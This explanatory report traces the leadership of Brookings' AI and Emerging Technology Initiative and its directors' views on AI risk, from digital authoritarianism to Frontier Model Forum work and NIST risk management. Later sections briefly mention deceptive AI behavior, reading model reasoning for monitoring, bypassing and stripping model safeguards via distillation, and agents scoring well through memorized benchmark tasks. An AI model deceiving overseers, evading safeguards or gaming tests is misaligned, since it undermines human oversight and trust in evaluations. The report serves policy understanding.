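# The Leaders of the Brookings Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative and Their Views on AI Risk

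## The founding in 2018 and the first people in charge

The Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology (AIET) Initiative coordinates AI policy research across the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Brookings set it up in 2018 under its president at the time, John R. Allen, a retired Marine Corps general. It is unclear who, if anyone, held the title of director in the first years. The two best-documented directors, Chris Meserole and Elham Tabassi, came later. Meserole, a political scientist, left in October 2023 to run the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-backed non-profit that works on the safety of the most capable AI models. Tabassi became director in March 2025 after a career at NIST, the US government's agency for measurement and technical standards.

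| Name | Post | Dates | Came from or left for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Director or chair, if there was one | 2018 to at least 2020 | Unknown |
| John R. Allen | Led the initiative while president of Brookings; formal title in it unknown | Leading it in January 2021, start unknown; left Brookings in June 2022 | Resigned |
| Chris Meserole | Deputy director | 2019 to 2020 | Moved up within the initiative |
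| Chris Meserole | Director of research and policy, later director | From 2020; director some time after January 2021, until October 2023 | Frontier Model Forum |
| Jessica Brandt | Policy director | Unknown | Left Brookings |
| No permanent director known | | October 2023 to March 2025 | |
| Elham Tabassi | Director | From March 2025 | Came from NIST |

### What it means to direct an initiative at Brookings

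Brookings was founded in 1916 and is funded by gifts and grants from individuals, companies, foundations and governments. Its scholars belong to permanent departments called research programs. In 2019 there were five: Economic Studies, Foreign Policy, Global Economy and Development, Governance Studies, and the Metropolitan Policy Program. A vice president runs each program, and the programs contain smaller centers. The Center for Technology Innovation, which produces much of Brookings' work on AI bias and regulation, is part of Governance Studies.

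The AIET Initiative cuts across this structure. Scholars who contribute to it still report to a program, and the director belongs to one too. Meserole was a fellow in Foreign Policy, and Tabassi joined Global Economy and Development as a senior fellow (Brookings 2025). The director's job is therefore mostly to coordinate and convene. When Brookings advertised it in 2024, according to a copy on the careers site Teal, it wanted someone to set the initiative's vision and strategy, make the institution's collective work on AI more visible, and organize meetings while continuing a research career. The initiative's current web page lists seven centers that the initiative helps to connect, including the Center for Universal Education, the Africa Growth Initiative and the John L. Thornton China Center.

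Brookings also takes no institutional position on the questions its scholars study, and its publications carry a notice that the conclusions belong solely to their authors. An essay by a director of the initiative is therefore evidence of that director's views, but a colleague's paper is not evidence of the director's views or the initiative's.

### Dating the launch

Brookings and the Frontier Model Forum's biography of Meserole both give 2018 as the founding year. Brookings' *2019 Annual Report* (2019) describes the initiative as already under way, and the CV of Meserole that Brookings (2020) posted in April 2020 lists him as its deputy director since 2019, so the founding date of 2020 that sometimes appears cannot be right.

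The annual report gives no exact launch date, but it places two related steps in 2018: Allen chose AI as an institution-wide priority, and a series of AI papers by scholars from across Brookings began that September. Allen may have contributed to the use of the later date, because he was still referring to the initiative's "recent creation" at a webinar in January 2021 (transcript in Brookings, *How Artificial Intelligence Is Transforming the United States and the World*, 2021).

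### Allen's priority and West's part in it

Allen became president in late 2017 and picked three subjects that he thought needed scholars from every program: the future of the middle class, American leadership in the 21st century, and AI with other emerging technologies. Brookings launched them in 2018 as its Presidential Research Priorities. Allen was personally involved in the technology priority, and he moderated the panel on using AI for security at a Brookings conference in June 2018, recorded in Brookings' *The Dawn of a New Era* (2018). He also chose emerging technologies as the biggest policy issue of the coming year in Brookings' *2019 trends to watch* (2019), for which more than 40 of its experts each named one issue.

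Allen's main partner was Darrell West, then vice president and director of Governance Studies. West had been a professor of political science at Brown University and was already writing about robots and the future of work. He introduced the June 2018 conference, wrote a report and a book on AI with Allen, and moderated the January 2021 webinar, where he credited Allen with encouraging Brookings scholars to take up new technologies.

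In its early plan for the initiative, Brookings divided the work into "workstreams", each led by a scholar from one of its programs. West led the workstream on AI governance, Nicol Turner Lee, a sociologist in Governance Studies, led the one on AI and bias, and Meserole led the one on AI and national security. Brookings also planned to bring in a project on democracies and emerging technology led by Alina Polyakova, a specialist on Russia and Europe in the Foreign Policy program.

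When Brookings presented this plan, it sorted the dangers of AI into two groups. The intentional ones were digital authoritarianism (governments using digital technology to watch, repress or manipulate people) and the surveillance state. The unintentional ones were disruption of the job market and algorithmic bias. Neither group included existential risk, the specialists' term for human extinction and permanent loss of control over AI.

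### Who held the top title

The same chapter of the 2019 report names Richard Reeves as leader of the Future of the Middle Class Initiative and Camille Busette as director of the Race, Prosperity, and Inclusion Initiative, but for the AIET Initiative it names only the workstream heads. Meserole's CVs list him as deputy director from 2019, and the version that Brookings (2021) posted in January 2021 lists him as director of research and policy since 2020. Neither CV names the person he was deputy to.

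The clearest statement of who led the initiative comes from Allen, who told the January 2021 audience, "I lead the program along with Brookings Fellow Chris Meserole." The event's participant list identifies him only as president of Brookings, so his title at the initiative, if he had one, is unknown. It is also unclear whether he had led it since 2018. Brookings' undated profile *Jessica Brandt* lists Brandt, a Foreign Policy fellow who worked on disinformation and foreign interference, as the initiative's former policy director, but doesn't say which years she held the position.

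### The risks West and Allen saw in 2018

*How artificial intelligence is transforming the world*, published in April 2018, is the fullest early account of what these leaders thought about AI. West and Allen (2018) wrote it for policymakers who were new to the subject. They begin with a 2017 survey in which only 17 percent of 1,500 senior US business leaders said they were familiar with AI. Much of the rest is a favorable description of AI's uses in finance, defense, health care, policing, transport and city services. They repeat a forecast by the accounting firm PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030.

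Among the harms, West and Allen discussed unfair decisions at some length. Facial recognition software that learns from mostly white faces does badly on Black and Asian ones. Chicago had a system that scored 400,000 people from 0 to 500 on their risk of committing future crimes, and critics feared it would unfairly target people of color. West and Allen also cited a Harvard study which found that Airbnb users with distinctly African American names were about 16 percent less likely to be accepted as guests, though this example fits less well because the hosts were the ones discriminating. They also worried about invasions of privacy, opaque algorithms that decide on mortgages or school places, and hacking. They described China as the world's leading AI-powered surveillance state. A self-driving Uber car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona the month before, and they used the case to show how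 unsettled legal liability was.

The passage on war draws on Allen's field and centers on "hyperwar", a term from a 2017 article by Allen and Amir Husain, a technology entrepreneur. West and Allen argued that AI sifts intelligence in close to real time, and that commanders hand routine decisions, and sometimes key ones, to machines. The side that decides faster generally wins, so each side has a reason to leave people out of more decisions, including decisions to fire. They thought that ethical debate about autonomous weapons held back China and Russia much less, and that where Western countries placed "humans in the loop" would determine whether they could compete. This is as close as the two came to the idea of people losing control of AI, but their concern was mainly that the West might lose a race against other states.

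They made nine recommendations:

- give researchers more access to data while protecting privacy;
- spend more public money on unclassified AI research;
- teach digital skills and prepare workers for AI;
- create a federal advisory committee on AI;
- work with state and local officials;
- regulate broad principles and leave specific algorithms alone;
- take complaints of bias seriously;
- keep mechanisms for human oversight and control;
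- punish malicious uses and strengthen cybersecurity.

Some of the recommendations were specific. For example, a bill in Congress would have given the advisory committee 540 days to report, but West and Allen wanted 180 because the field was moving so fast.

West and Allen argued most fully for their advice on regulation. They wrote that governments should decide what they want from AI and pass laws to that end, and that inspecting the "black boxes" of individual algorithms would slow innovation. As a warning, they cited the European Union, arguing that its data rules would deprive its carmakers of the detailed maps that self-driving vehicles need. This advice is in tension with their section on bias, which asks for more transparency about how AI systems work. The two positions are partly compatible, because they proposed to address bias by extending existing discrimination law to digital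 platforms, and a court can find that a lender treated people unfairly without a regulator having approved the lender's code. But someone must still show what the system did, and West and Allen did not explain how.

West and Allen mostly passed on other people's ideas about human oversight. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, had proposed that AI systems obey the laws that bind people, disclose that they are machines, and keep confidential information confidential. The IEEE, an engineering body, wanted systems to follow accepted human norms. A third group had asked 1.3 million people whom a runaway car should spare and used the answers to automate the choice, which does not fit well under human control. None of these measures would let a person halt a system that is already running. West and Allen also did not apply the recommendation to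 the autonomous weapons they had discussed earlier, where they said the pressure to remove people was strongest.

They did not discuss human extinction or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle as wide a range of tasks as a person can, and they gave no reason for leaving either out. The omission stands out because they concluded that AI might become "the single most influential human innovation in history." The dangers they did discuss were ones that courts, regulators and armies already knew how to think about.

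Amazon paid for the publication. Allen sat on the board of directors of Spark Cognition and the board of advisors of Amida Technology, both companies in the fields it covered. West and Allen's text discloses all three ties. Nothing suggests that they shaped the conclusions, although Amazon could welcome the recommendation against regulating specific algorithms. Brookings (2018) put the publication first in a year-end list of ten things it had learned from its research.

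### The *Blueprint* series and *Turning Point*

Brookings' *A Blueprint for the Future of AI* (2018) is a series of papers that began in September 2018 and ran into 2019. Scholars from across the institution each wrote about how AI affects their own subject: city government, access to credit, school placement, energy, trade, or national security. In his introduction, which the research blog beSpacific reposted, Allen called for "minimizing the risks to humanity along the way". In context, the phrase covers the whole range of social and political change, from health care to gene editing.

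Brookings' own press published West and Allen's book *Turning Point: Policymaking in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* in 2020. The book extends the approach of their 2018 report. A review published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes chapters on health care, education, transportation, e-commerce and defense. It also describes the book's coverage of the public backlash against technology companies, AI policy in China and the European Union, and proposals for ethical safeguards.

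West and Allen did discuss AGI later, as a distant prospect. At the January 2021 webinar, Allen said that AI had "a long way to go" before it resembled true general intelligence, but that people should prepare for that future. In the same speech he used the word "existential" for climate change and COVID-19, and presented AI as a help against both. Brookings updated the glossary that accompanied the book in October 2021. According to its entry on AGI, many people see such systems as a threat to human beings because they would exceed human capabilities, but experts disagree sharply about whether they are 50 years away, or 100, or more. Another entry defines "techno-dystopia" as technology dominating humanity, a vision described there as common in movies, literature and video games. West and Allen put the danger so far off that it had little bearing on the policies they recommended.

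### Allen's departure

Allen resigned as president of Brookings in June 2022, for reasons unconnected with AI. The Associated Press had reported days earlier that the FBI had seized his electronic data. Investigators were looking into whether he had secretly lobbied the US government for Qatar in 2017. Brookings put him on leave, and he resigned within the week. Allen denied wrongdoing. Brookings' leaders wrote in the *2022 Annual Report* (2022) of "a year of transition" at the top of the institution. In January 2023 Allen's lawyer announced that the Justice Department had closed the investigation and would bring no charges.

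## Chris Meserole's leadership and his move to the Frontier Model Forum, to 2023

When John R. Allen resigned in June 2022, Chris Meserole had worked at the initiative for about three years. He came to AI from the study of political violence. He has a doctorate in comparative politics and political methodology from the University of Maryland. A biography by the RESOLVE Network, a research consortium on violent extremism, lists extremists' use of digital technology first among his research subjects. In November 2018, shortly before he joined the initiative, he was a fellow in Brookings' Center for Middle East Policy.

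Meserole was promoted to director some time after January 2021. The exact date is hard to establish because the biographies that give him that title, such as the one at Lawfare, a website on law and national security, are undated.

Jessica Brandt, the initiative's former policy director, belonged to the Strobe Talbott Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology in Brookings's Foreign Policy program. She worked on foreign interference, disinformation, the effects of new technologies on liberal democracies, and digital authoritarianism, which Meserole also worked on. Brookings now lists her as a former expert but doesn't say where she went next.

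### The 2018 essay on AI and the security dilemma

Meserole (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, argued that AI would worsen the security dilemma between the United States and China. In this dilemma, which scholars of international relations first formulated in 1949, a country that can't tell what its rival intends builds up its forces as a precaution. The rival takes the build-up for aggression and does the same, and both end up less safe, possibly at war, though neither wanted war.

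Meserole reasoned that nobody knew how armies would use AI or how powerful it would become. Engineers build AI into tanks, submarines, command centers and supply systems, and a rival might combine these in a way no one expected. In the 1930s the major powers all knew roughly what radar, aircraft and mechanized artillery could do, but they didn't know how those would work together until Germany overran Poland and France. As for how powerful AI would become, Meserole thought progress in algorithms, data and computing was regular enough to forecast over a few years but not over the long run.

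For the uncertainty about use, he recommended war games and public demonstrations, such as a Chinese navy test of more than 50 drones. The uncertainty about power was harder, and he considered three policies:

- **Full cooperation.** The two countries would trade freely in commercial AI and set up joint bodies to monitor military uses. Meserole thought they distrusted each other too much for this.
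- **Full competition.** Each would impose strict export controls and build its own industry. Separating the supply chains would cost too much, and it would also make each side more ignorant of the other, since markets reveal what a rival's companies can do.
- **Partial cooperation and competition.** Each would restrict some hardware and software, and the two would share information about whatever they restricted.

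He chose partial cooperation as the "least worst option", and suggested trading freely in AI applications while restricting the hardware needed to produce them. He admitted that the policy could fail if governments picked the restricted items ad hoc. A rival can also read export controls as hostile, so the remedy could worsen the dilemma, and Meserole did not explain how the information channels would survive that. He was too quick to expect quantum computers and neuromorphic chips, which imitate the structure of the brain, to be the decisive hardware. Today's leading models run on successors of the ordinary AI processors of 2018.

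Nothing in the essay concerns an AI system acting against the people who operate it. The danger is that two governments misjudge each other.

### The 2019 report on digital authoritarianism

Meserole's best-known work at Brookings is about governments that use technology against people. Polyakova and Meserole (2019) argued in *Exporting digital authoritarianism* that China and Russia had each found a way to use information technology for repression, and that both were selling it abroad. They disputed the hope, which Hillary Clinton had voiced as secretary of state in 2010, that the free flow of information would lead to more freedom and democracy.

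China's version depends on AI. Its security services had installed far more cameras than people could watch, so they needed software to pick out and follow individuals. The Chinese company SenseTime aimed to build a system that could monitor 100,000 high-resolution video feeds at once. At a concert in 2018, facial recognition picked out a suspected fugitive among 60,000 people, and police arrested him within minutes. The harshest use was in Xinjiang, where the authorities were holding up to a million people in camps and prisons. Police there scanned the eyes of Uighurs at checkpoints, collected their DNA and made some of them install spyware on their phones.

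Polyakova and Meserole described China's national "social credit" score, which was supposed to rate each citizen's trustworthiness, as more an aspiration than a reality. They also thought the government would miss its target of covering all public spaces with cameras by 2020.

Russia's version is cheaper and cruder. Under a system called SORM, internet providers install equipment that copies all traffic to the FSB, the domestic security service. The state relies more on broad laws and intimidating companies than on filtering what people see. This approach often fails. When Russia tried to block the messaging app Telegram in April 2018, it blocked at least 18 million internet addresses, which disrupted banks and transport, but Telegram stayed online. Polyakova and Meserole still thought this model might spread further than China's, because many more governments can match Russia's budget and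 skills than China's.

As evidence of export, they reported that at least 18 countries used Chinese surveillance systems and at least 36 governments had attended Chinese-led training on "new media" or "information management". Ecuador sent footage from 4,300 cameras to its intelligence services. Ethiopia's security services used equipment from the Chinese company ZTE to monitor journalists and opposition activists. Several former Soviet states had copied SORM and the laws that go with it.

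They proposed that the United States and Europe tighten controls on the advanced processors and sensors that China could not yet make, and impose heavy sanctions on companies, including Western ones, that supply regimes practicing mass surveillance without safeguards. They also wanted governments to teach young people to recognize manipulation, and democracies, companies and civil society to agree on a code of conduct for personal data and social media. Their most ambitious proposal was that democracies offer their own surveillance systems that improve security and still protect civil liberties, but it was also the vaguest because they gave no example of such a system.

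War on the Rocks' *Understanding and Rolling Back Digital Authoritarianism* disputes this view. It accepts that China subsidizes and sells the technology, but denies that this amounts to a dedicated effort to remake other countries in its image. It argues that local politics influences who buys the systems and how they use them more than Chinese strategy does. The cases in the 2019 report fit either account, because they show that governments bought Chinese equipment and that some abused it, but not that Beijing's sales effort caused the abuse. If local demand matters more, sanctions on suppliers will achieve less than Polyakova and Meserole hoped, because a determined buyer can buy from someone else.

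### Did his concerns change before he left?

A biography on the website of the think tank CNAS, from Meserole's time as deputy director at Brookings, says he aimed to find policies to stop the spread of digital authoritarianism. After he moved to the Frontier Model Forum, the Federation of American Scientists described him as working on standards for AI safety and evaluation, particularly for advanced models "whose capability profile remains unknown". His subject had clearly changed by then, and some of his work in between suggests the same shift.

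According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Meet Chris Meserole*, he helped lead an international group on recommendation algorithms and violent extremism for the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. In 2022 he opened a session on algorithmic transparency at a summit of the Christchurch Call, a campaign against terrorist content online. He also organized a track-two dialogue (talks outside formal diplomacy) between American and Chinese experts on AI and national security, which focused on AI safety and testing. These projects dealt with how a system behaves and how outsiders could find out, as well as who is using it.

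There is too little evidence to say whether or when Meserole changed his views. Most of it comes from biographies, and anyone writing one after he took the new job had a reason to emphasize whatever suited it. He seems not to have written an essay on large language models in 2022 or 2023 that would explain his reasoning.

### The appointment of October 25, 2023

In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI chose Meserole as the first executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, which they had founded that July. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* described his mission as advancing research on AI safety, identifying good safety practices, sharing knowledge with policymakers and others, and supporting the use of AI on society's biggest problems. None of these aims gives the Forum authority to inspect its members or stop them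 from releasing a model. The Forum's *Our mission* no longer lists the fourth aim among its mandates.

In the announcement, Meserole said that the most powerful models "hold enormous promise for society" but that people first needed to better understand how to develop and evaluate them safely, though he did not name a particular danger.

The companies announced the AI Safety Fund on the same day, with more than $10 million for independent researchers at universities, research institutes and startups. The money came from the four companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The fund's main purpose was to pay for new tests of dangerous capabilities, including better red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system do harm. Earlier that year, the companies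 had promised the White House that they would help outsiders find and report flaws in their systems, and they presented the fund as part of keeping that promise. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, was to run the fund with advice from a committee of outside experts, company experts and experienced grantmakers.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), the fund grew to $12 million. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and over $5.2 million to 11 more in November 2025. One grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measure whether a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. Another funded about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models could assist with bacterial weapons. When the Meridian Institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum itself took over the fund.

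### What Meserole has done at the Forum

Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, bringing the membership to six companies. The Forum remains small, with operating revenue of $2 million in fiscal year 2024 and $3 million in 2025. In December 2025, Meserole listed three achievements in his *Annual Letter from the Executive Director*: the grants, guidance on frontier AI frameworks, and an agreement on sharing information. The frameworks are companies' plans for managing the most severe risks of their most advanced models. They cover which capabilities count as dangerous, how to test for them, and which safeguards to add.

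The members signed the information-sharing agreement in March 2025. It covers ways to bypass a model's safeguards, threats of theft or tampering, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum includes chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and "model autonomy" in that last category. It has also worked on risks that come from the models themselves. Some of the fund's first grants went to research on detecting deceptive behavior by AI, and Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists a January 2026 brief on whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. But the Forum describes its primary focus as weapons and advanced cyber threats.

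Meserole's own fullest statement in the job, his testimony to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity on June 4, 2026, has the same emphasis. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, argued that nobody should have been surprised by Mythos's abilities. In early 2025, researchers had forecast that models would score 87 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, a year later. The leading models scored about 80 percent at the start of 2026, and Mythos then reached 93 percent. AI systems had also been finding previously unknown flaws in real software since 2024.

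This is reasonable evidence that the general direction was predictable, but weaker evidence that Mythos itself was, since repairing software and attacking it are different skills.

He then discussed who would misuse such models. Groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had already used AI agents at every stage of an attack, from scouting a target to stealing its data, and criminals with little skill were selling ransomware that AI had written. He was most worried about water companies, hospitals and local governments with weak defenses. Skilled attackers used to ignore them as not worth the effort, but automation makes them easier to attack.

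He thought "adversarial distillation" made all of this worse. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. When a rival does this on a large scale without permission, the new model picks up the abilities of the original but not its safeguards. If the rival then releases it openly, anyone can use it.

He wanted defenders to get the strongest tools first and companies to limit what each AI agent can reach. He thought researchers needed harder tests, because many models scored too well on the existing ones for the results to mean much. He also wanted governments and companies to build on their existing channels for exchanging warnings, and asked for clearer guidance on what competitors may tell each other under antitrust and export control law.

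His views have changed only partly since his Brookings years. In 2019 he worried about AI tools that governments bought for surveillance. In 2026 he worried about general-purpose models that could find and exploit flaws on their own, but he still mainly feared their use by hostile states and criminals. His preferred remedy has changed even less. In 2018 he wanted the United States and China to tell each other more about what their AI could do, and he told the subcommittee that he joined the Forum because the world would need "trusted and credible channels" for information about frontier models.

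### The dispute over industry self-governance

All six members of the Forum's board work for the companies that fund it. Several have jobs in policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. The obvious objection is that the Forum can't be expected to act against those companies.

Delia Ramirez, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, argued against relying on voluntary measures at the hearing where Meserole testified, though she did not single out the Forum (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). She wanted rules with legal consequences and "no voluntary pledges", and said companies should have to prove their systems safe before release. She praised a bill in her home state of Illinois that would require developers of frontier models to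 let a third party audit their safety practices.

The Forum's documents contain only a partial, indirect answer to this. The Forum says it provides public benefits, shares what it learns with governments and the public, and does not lobby. Meserole told the subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policies, to keep those information-sharing channels credible. The Forum has also paid for independent research and published a report on third-party assessments in August 2025.

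The rule against lobbying addresses a different worry, that the companies might use the Forum to influence the law. It doesn't give anyone the power to check them. Independent research is a better safeguard, but the AI Safety Fund became less independent of the companies when the Forum began managing it. Outside testing doesn't settle the matter either. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for NPR that Anthropic and OpenAI were giving outside testers more work, and that people questioned the testers' independence and the state of their science.

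Three of the Forum's members now want something stronger. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for testing frontier models (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). He based the idea on FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). The companies had first wanted federal oversight (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead without the government and hoped to launch by early 2027. Going ahead without the government is a large departure from FINRA, which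 answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Li Jia (李佳, 2026), summarizing the report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, described plans for the new body to support testing before release, set rules for reporting accidents and accredit auditors. The new body would share the Forum's broad aims but have more power to act on them. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted this would solve much, and said companies and policymakers sometimes set up new organizations in response to public worry.

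Others think self-regulation is a good start. In October 2026 the White House and leading AI companies released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called it in many ways a positive step but said it left questions open. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objected that a handful of executives and officials were making these decisions in private and that voters could not hold them to account. She cited a poll in which 57 percent of Americans favored immediate federal regulation.

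The Forum has meanwhile kept to technical work. Its latest release, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, proposes a common scale for rating how serious a failure of a model's safeguards is. The framework is open for public comment until December 21, 2026.

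## The vacancy after Meserole and Elham Tabassi's directorship, 2023 to 2026

Chris Meserole's move to the Frontier Model Forum became public in October 2023, and Elham Tabassi started as director on March 10, 2025. In the roughly sixteen months between, the AIET Initiative had no known permanent director, and it is unclear whether anyone served as acting director.

The initiative continued its work during the vacancy. In 2024 its staff included Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow, and Derek Belle, the associate director. Wirtschafter, a political scientist, had earlier been the initiative's senior data analyst and also belongs to the Foreign Policy program. According to the Brookings page *Valerie Wirtschafter*, she studies the erosion of democracy and the spread of information online, including Russian state media on TikTok. She oversees the adoption of data science across Brookings and co-led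 the writing of its provisional principles for using generative AI. Belle's title comes from the byline of an article the two wrote together, in a copy kept by the website Longterm Wiki. For the last months of the vacancy, the initiative's page listed work by Molly Kinder, Joshua Meltzer and others, along with events in Washington, Atlanta and online.

### Wirtschafter and Belle on the 2024 election

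Wirtschafter and Belle published *What does the 2024 election mean for the future of AI governance?* on July 25, 2024, when Kamala Harris was about to become the Democratic candidate. They compared the AI policies of the first Trump administration with Biden's and found some surprising overlap. Both administrations promoted AI, restricted exports of chip technology to China and supported international principles. Biden put more weight on preventing harm, and in October 2023 he ordered developers of advanced AI systems to share their safety test results with the government.

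Wirtschafter and Belle thought this policy was easy to undo. Members of Congress had introduced 298 bills on AI since 2017, 183 of them after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, but Congress had passed no comprehensive law. Biden had relied on executive orders, which a successor can revoke, and Trump had promised to revoke the main one "on day one". Wirtschafter and Belle thought the most serious loss would be the rule on sharing test results, because hardly any other binding rules required developers of the most powerful models to disclose anything. They expected Trump to prefer voluntary commitments, to stay interested in extreme harms such as those from biotechnology, and to pay less attention to civil rights.

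Much of this was right. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and his June 2026 order on frontier models set up a voluntary scheme. Their forecast on chips was less accurate. They expected export controls on China to continue or tighten, but in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips there.

Wirtschafter and Belle also wrote that both parties were coming to see catastrophic risk from frontier models as an important policy issue, but they did not say how large they thought the risk was. Darrell West and John R. Allen had not raised this risk in their 2018 report.

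### Tabassi's appointment and career

Cecilia Rouse, the president of Brookings, announced Tabassi's appointment on January 30, 2025. Rouse was confident that Tabassi would help decision-makers "build a safer, more secure, and trustworthy future".

Tabassi is an electrical engineer with degrees from Sharif University of Technology in Iran and Santa Clara University in California. According to Brookings, she spent more than 25 years in the civil service under presidents of both parties. At NIST she invented an algorithm, now a global standard, that scores the quality of fingerprint images. She led the creation of NIST's AI Innovation Lab in 2018, became the agency's chief AI advisor, and was the first to coordinate AI standards across the federal government. She also managed the work of the National AI Advisory Committee, the kind of body that West and Allen had recommended in 2018. *TIME*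 put her on its 2023 list of the 100 most influential people in AI.

Tabassi came from a laboratory that mostly tests whether machines do what their makers claim. Her predecessors, Allen and Meserole, came from the military and the study of political violence, and both worried most about what hostile governments would do with AI.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

Tabassi's best-known work is the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for any organization that builds, buys or uses AI. She was its lead author, and NIST published it in January 2023 on instructions from Congress.

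NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how large its consequences would be. A rare but fatal error can therefore matter more than a frequent trivial one. The framework also lists seven traits of a trustworthy AI system:

- valid and reliable, meaning that it does its intended job and keeps doing it;
- safe;
- secure and resilient, against both attacks and unexpected conditions;
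- accountable and transparent;
- explainable and interpretable, so that people can understand how it reached a result and what the result means;
- privacy-enhanced;
- fair, with harmful bias managed.

These traits can conflict. The most accurate model may be one nobody can explain, and NIST leaves each organization to decide which trait matters more in its case.

The practical part of the framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a hospital is thinking of buying software that ranks emergency patients by how urgently they need a doctor.

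To *govern* the risk, the hospital decides who is responsible for it. It might give the head of emergency medicine the power to switch the software off, and write down how many missed emergencies it will tolerate. Governing continues throughout the other three functions.

To *map* the risk, staff work out where and how people will use the software and what could go wrong. They might learn that its developer trained it on another hospital's records, that it depends on notes in English, and that tired nurses tend to accept its ranking without checking.

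To *measure* the risk, the staff test the software on past cases. Say it misses 2 percent of critically ill patients overall, while the nurses missed 4 percent. When the staff split up the results by language, they find that the software misses 8 percent of critically ill patients who speak little English.

The hospital *manages* the risk by acting on what it has found. It could let the nurses rank those patients, use the software as a second opinion for everyone else, record the software's errors and repeat the tests every few months. It could also decide not to buy the software.

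The main criticism is that the framework is voluntary and sets no thresholds. The hospital could discover the 8 percent, write it down and use the software for everyone anyway, and it would still have gone through all four functions.

In NIST's defense, it is a measurement agency and has no power to regulate hospitals. A single threshold would also make little sense for a guide that covers both emergency medicine and film recommendations. Lawmakers, regulators and customers can add their own limits or incentives. In 2024, Colorado's legislature passed an AI law that gave a legal defense to companies that followed the framework and corrected their own violations. Some people also think standards work best when they are voluntary. *Technical Standards and Artificial Intelligence*, from the App Association, a trade group, describes technical standardization as always voluntary. Other countries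 can also adopt a flexible guide more easily. Ishita Deshmukh, writing for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, notes that American AI standards have become the default template in other countries.

This explains why NIST left the thresholds out, but someone still has to set them. No test can settle how many missed emergencies are too many, because that depends on what a hospital owes its patients. *The Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) makes the related point that talk of "standards" in AI policy sometimes obscures important policy decisions.

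NIST comes closest to setting a limit when it advises organizations to stop developing and deploying a system if severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage the danger. Each organization still judges for itself whether these conditions apply.

In 2018, West and Allen left open how anyone would show what a biased system had done. The framework helps with this because a hospital that had followed its four functions would have the test results on file.

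### "We cannot govern what we cannot measure"

At Brookings, Tabassi has concentrated on the third function. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) begins with the sentence "We cannot govern what we cannot measure", which also appears on the initiative's current web page. The article summarizes a workshop that Brookings, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley held with more than 40 experts on October 14, 2025, so its views are partly those of the participants.

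The subject is agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue open-ended goals and act on their own for long periods. Most existing tests, or benchmarks, give a model a fixed set of tasks and report a score. Tabassi and colleagues think this works badly for agents. An agent may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, which a single score doesn't show. It may also have memorized the answers because the tasks were in its training data. Developers who compete on a benchmark have a reason to optimize for it even if the model doesn't get better at anything else. They can also often raise the score by letting the model use more computing power, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how much was used.

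They want more testing in realistic conditions, such as pilots with real users, and monitoring after release. They also recommend borrowing from psychology, political science and medicine, where researchers have long had to check that a test measures what it is supposed to measure and predicts what happens outside the laboratory.

They compared agents to the Wright brothers' first aircraft, impressive in a demonstration but far from reliable enough for regular service. Agents have improved a lot since that workshop. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models can now complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. METR's threshold for this estimate is a 50% success rate, which is a good measure of capability, but a hospital or a bank would want a much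 higher rate.

Many other experts agree that the tests are inadequate. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which more than a hundred experts concluded that evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance.

The sharper disagreement is over whether better tests would solve the problem. In *AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser and colleagues (2026) accept that benchmarks and red teaming can be valuable, but argue that these tests are produced by the same system as the models they assess, under the same competitive pressures and institutional incentives. On this view, oversight that relies on measurement has a structural weakness.

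Tabassi and colleagues partly anticipate this. They warn about developers optimizing for benchmarks and call for credible, independent assessments. They also admit that grants alone probably can't pay for the independent evaluators, but propose only more research into funding. If AI companies end up paying, Gasser and colleagues' objection applies fully.

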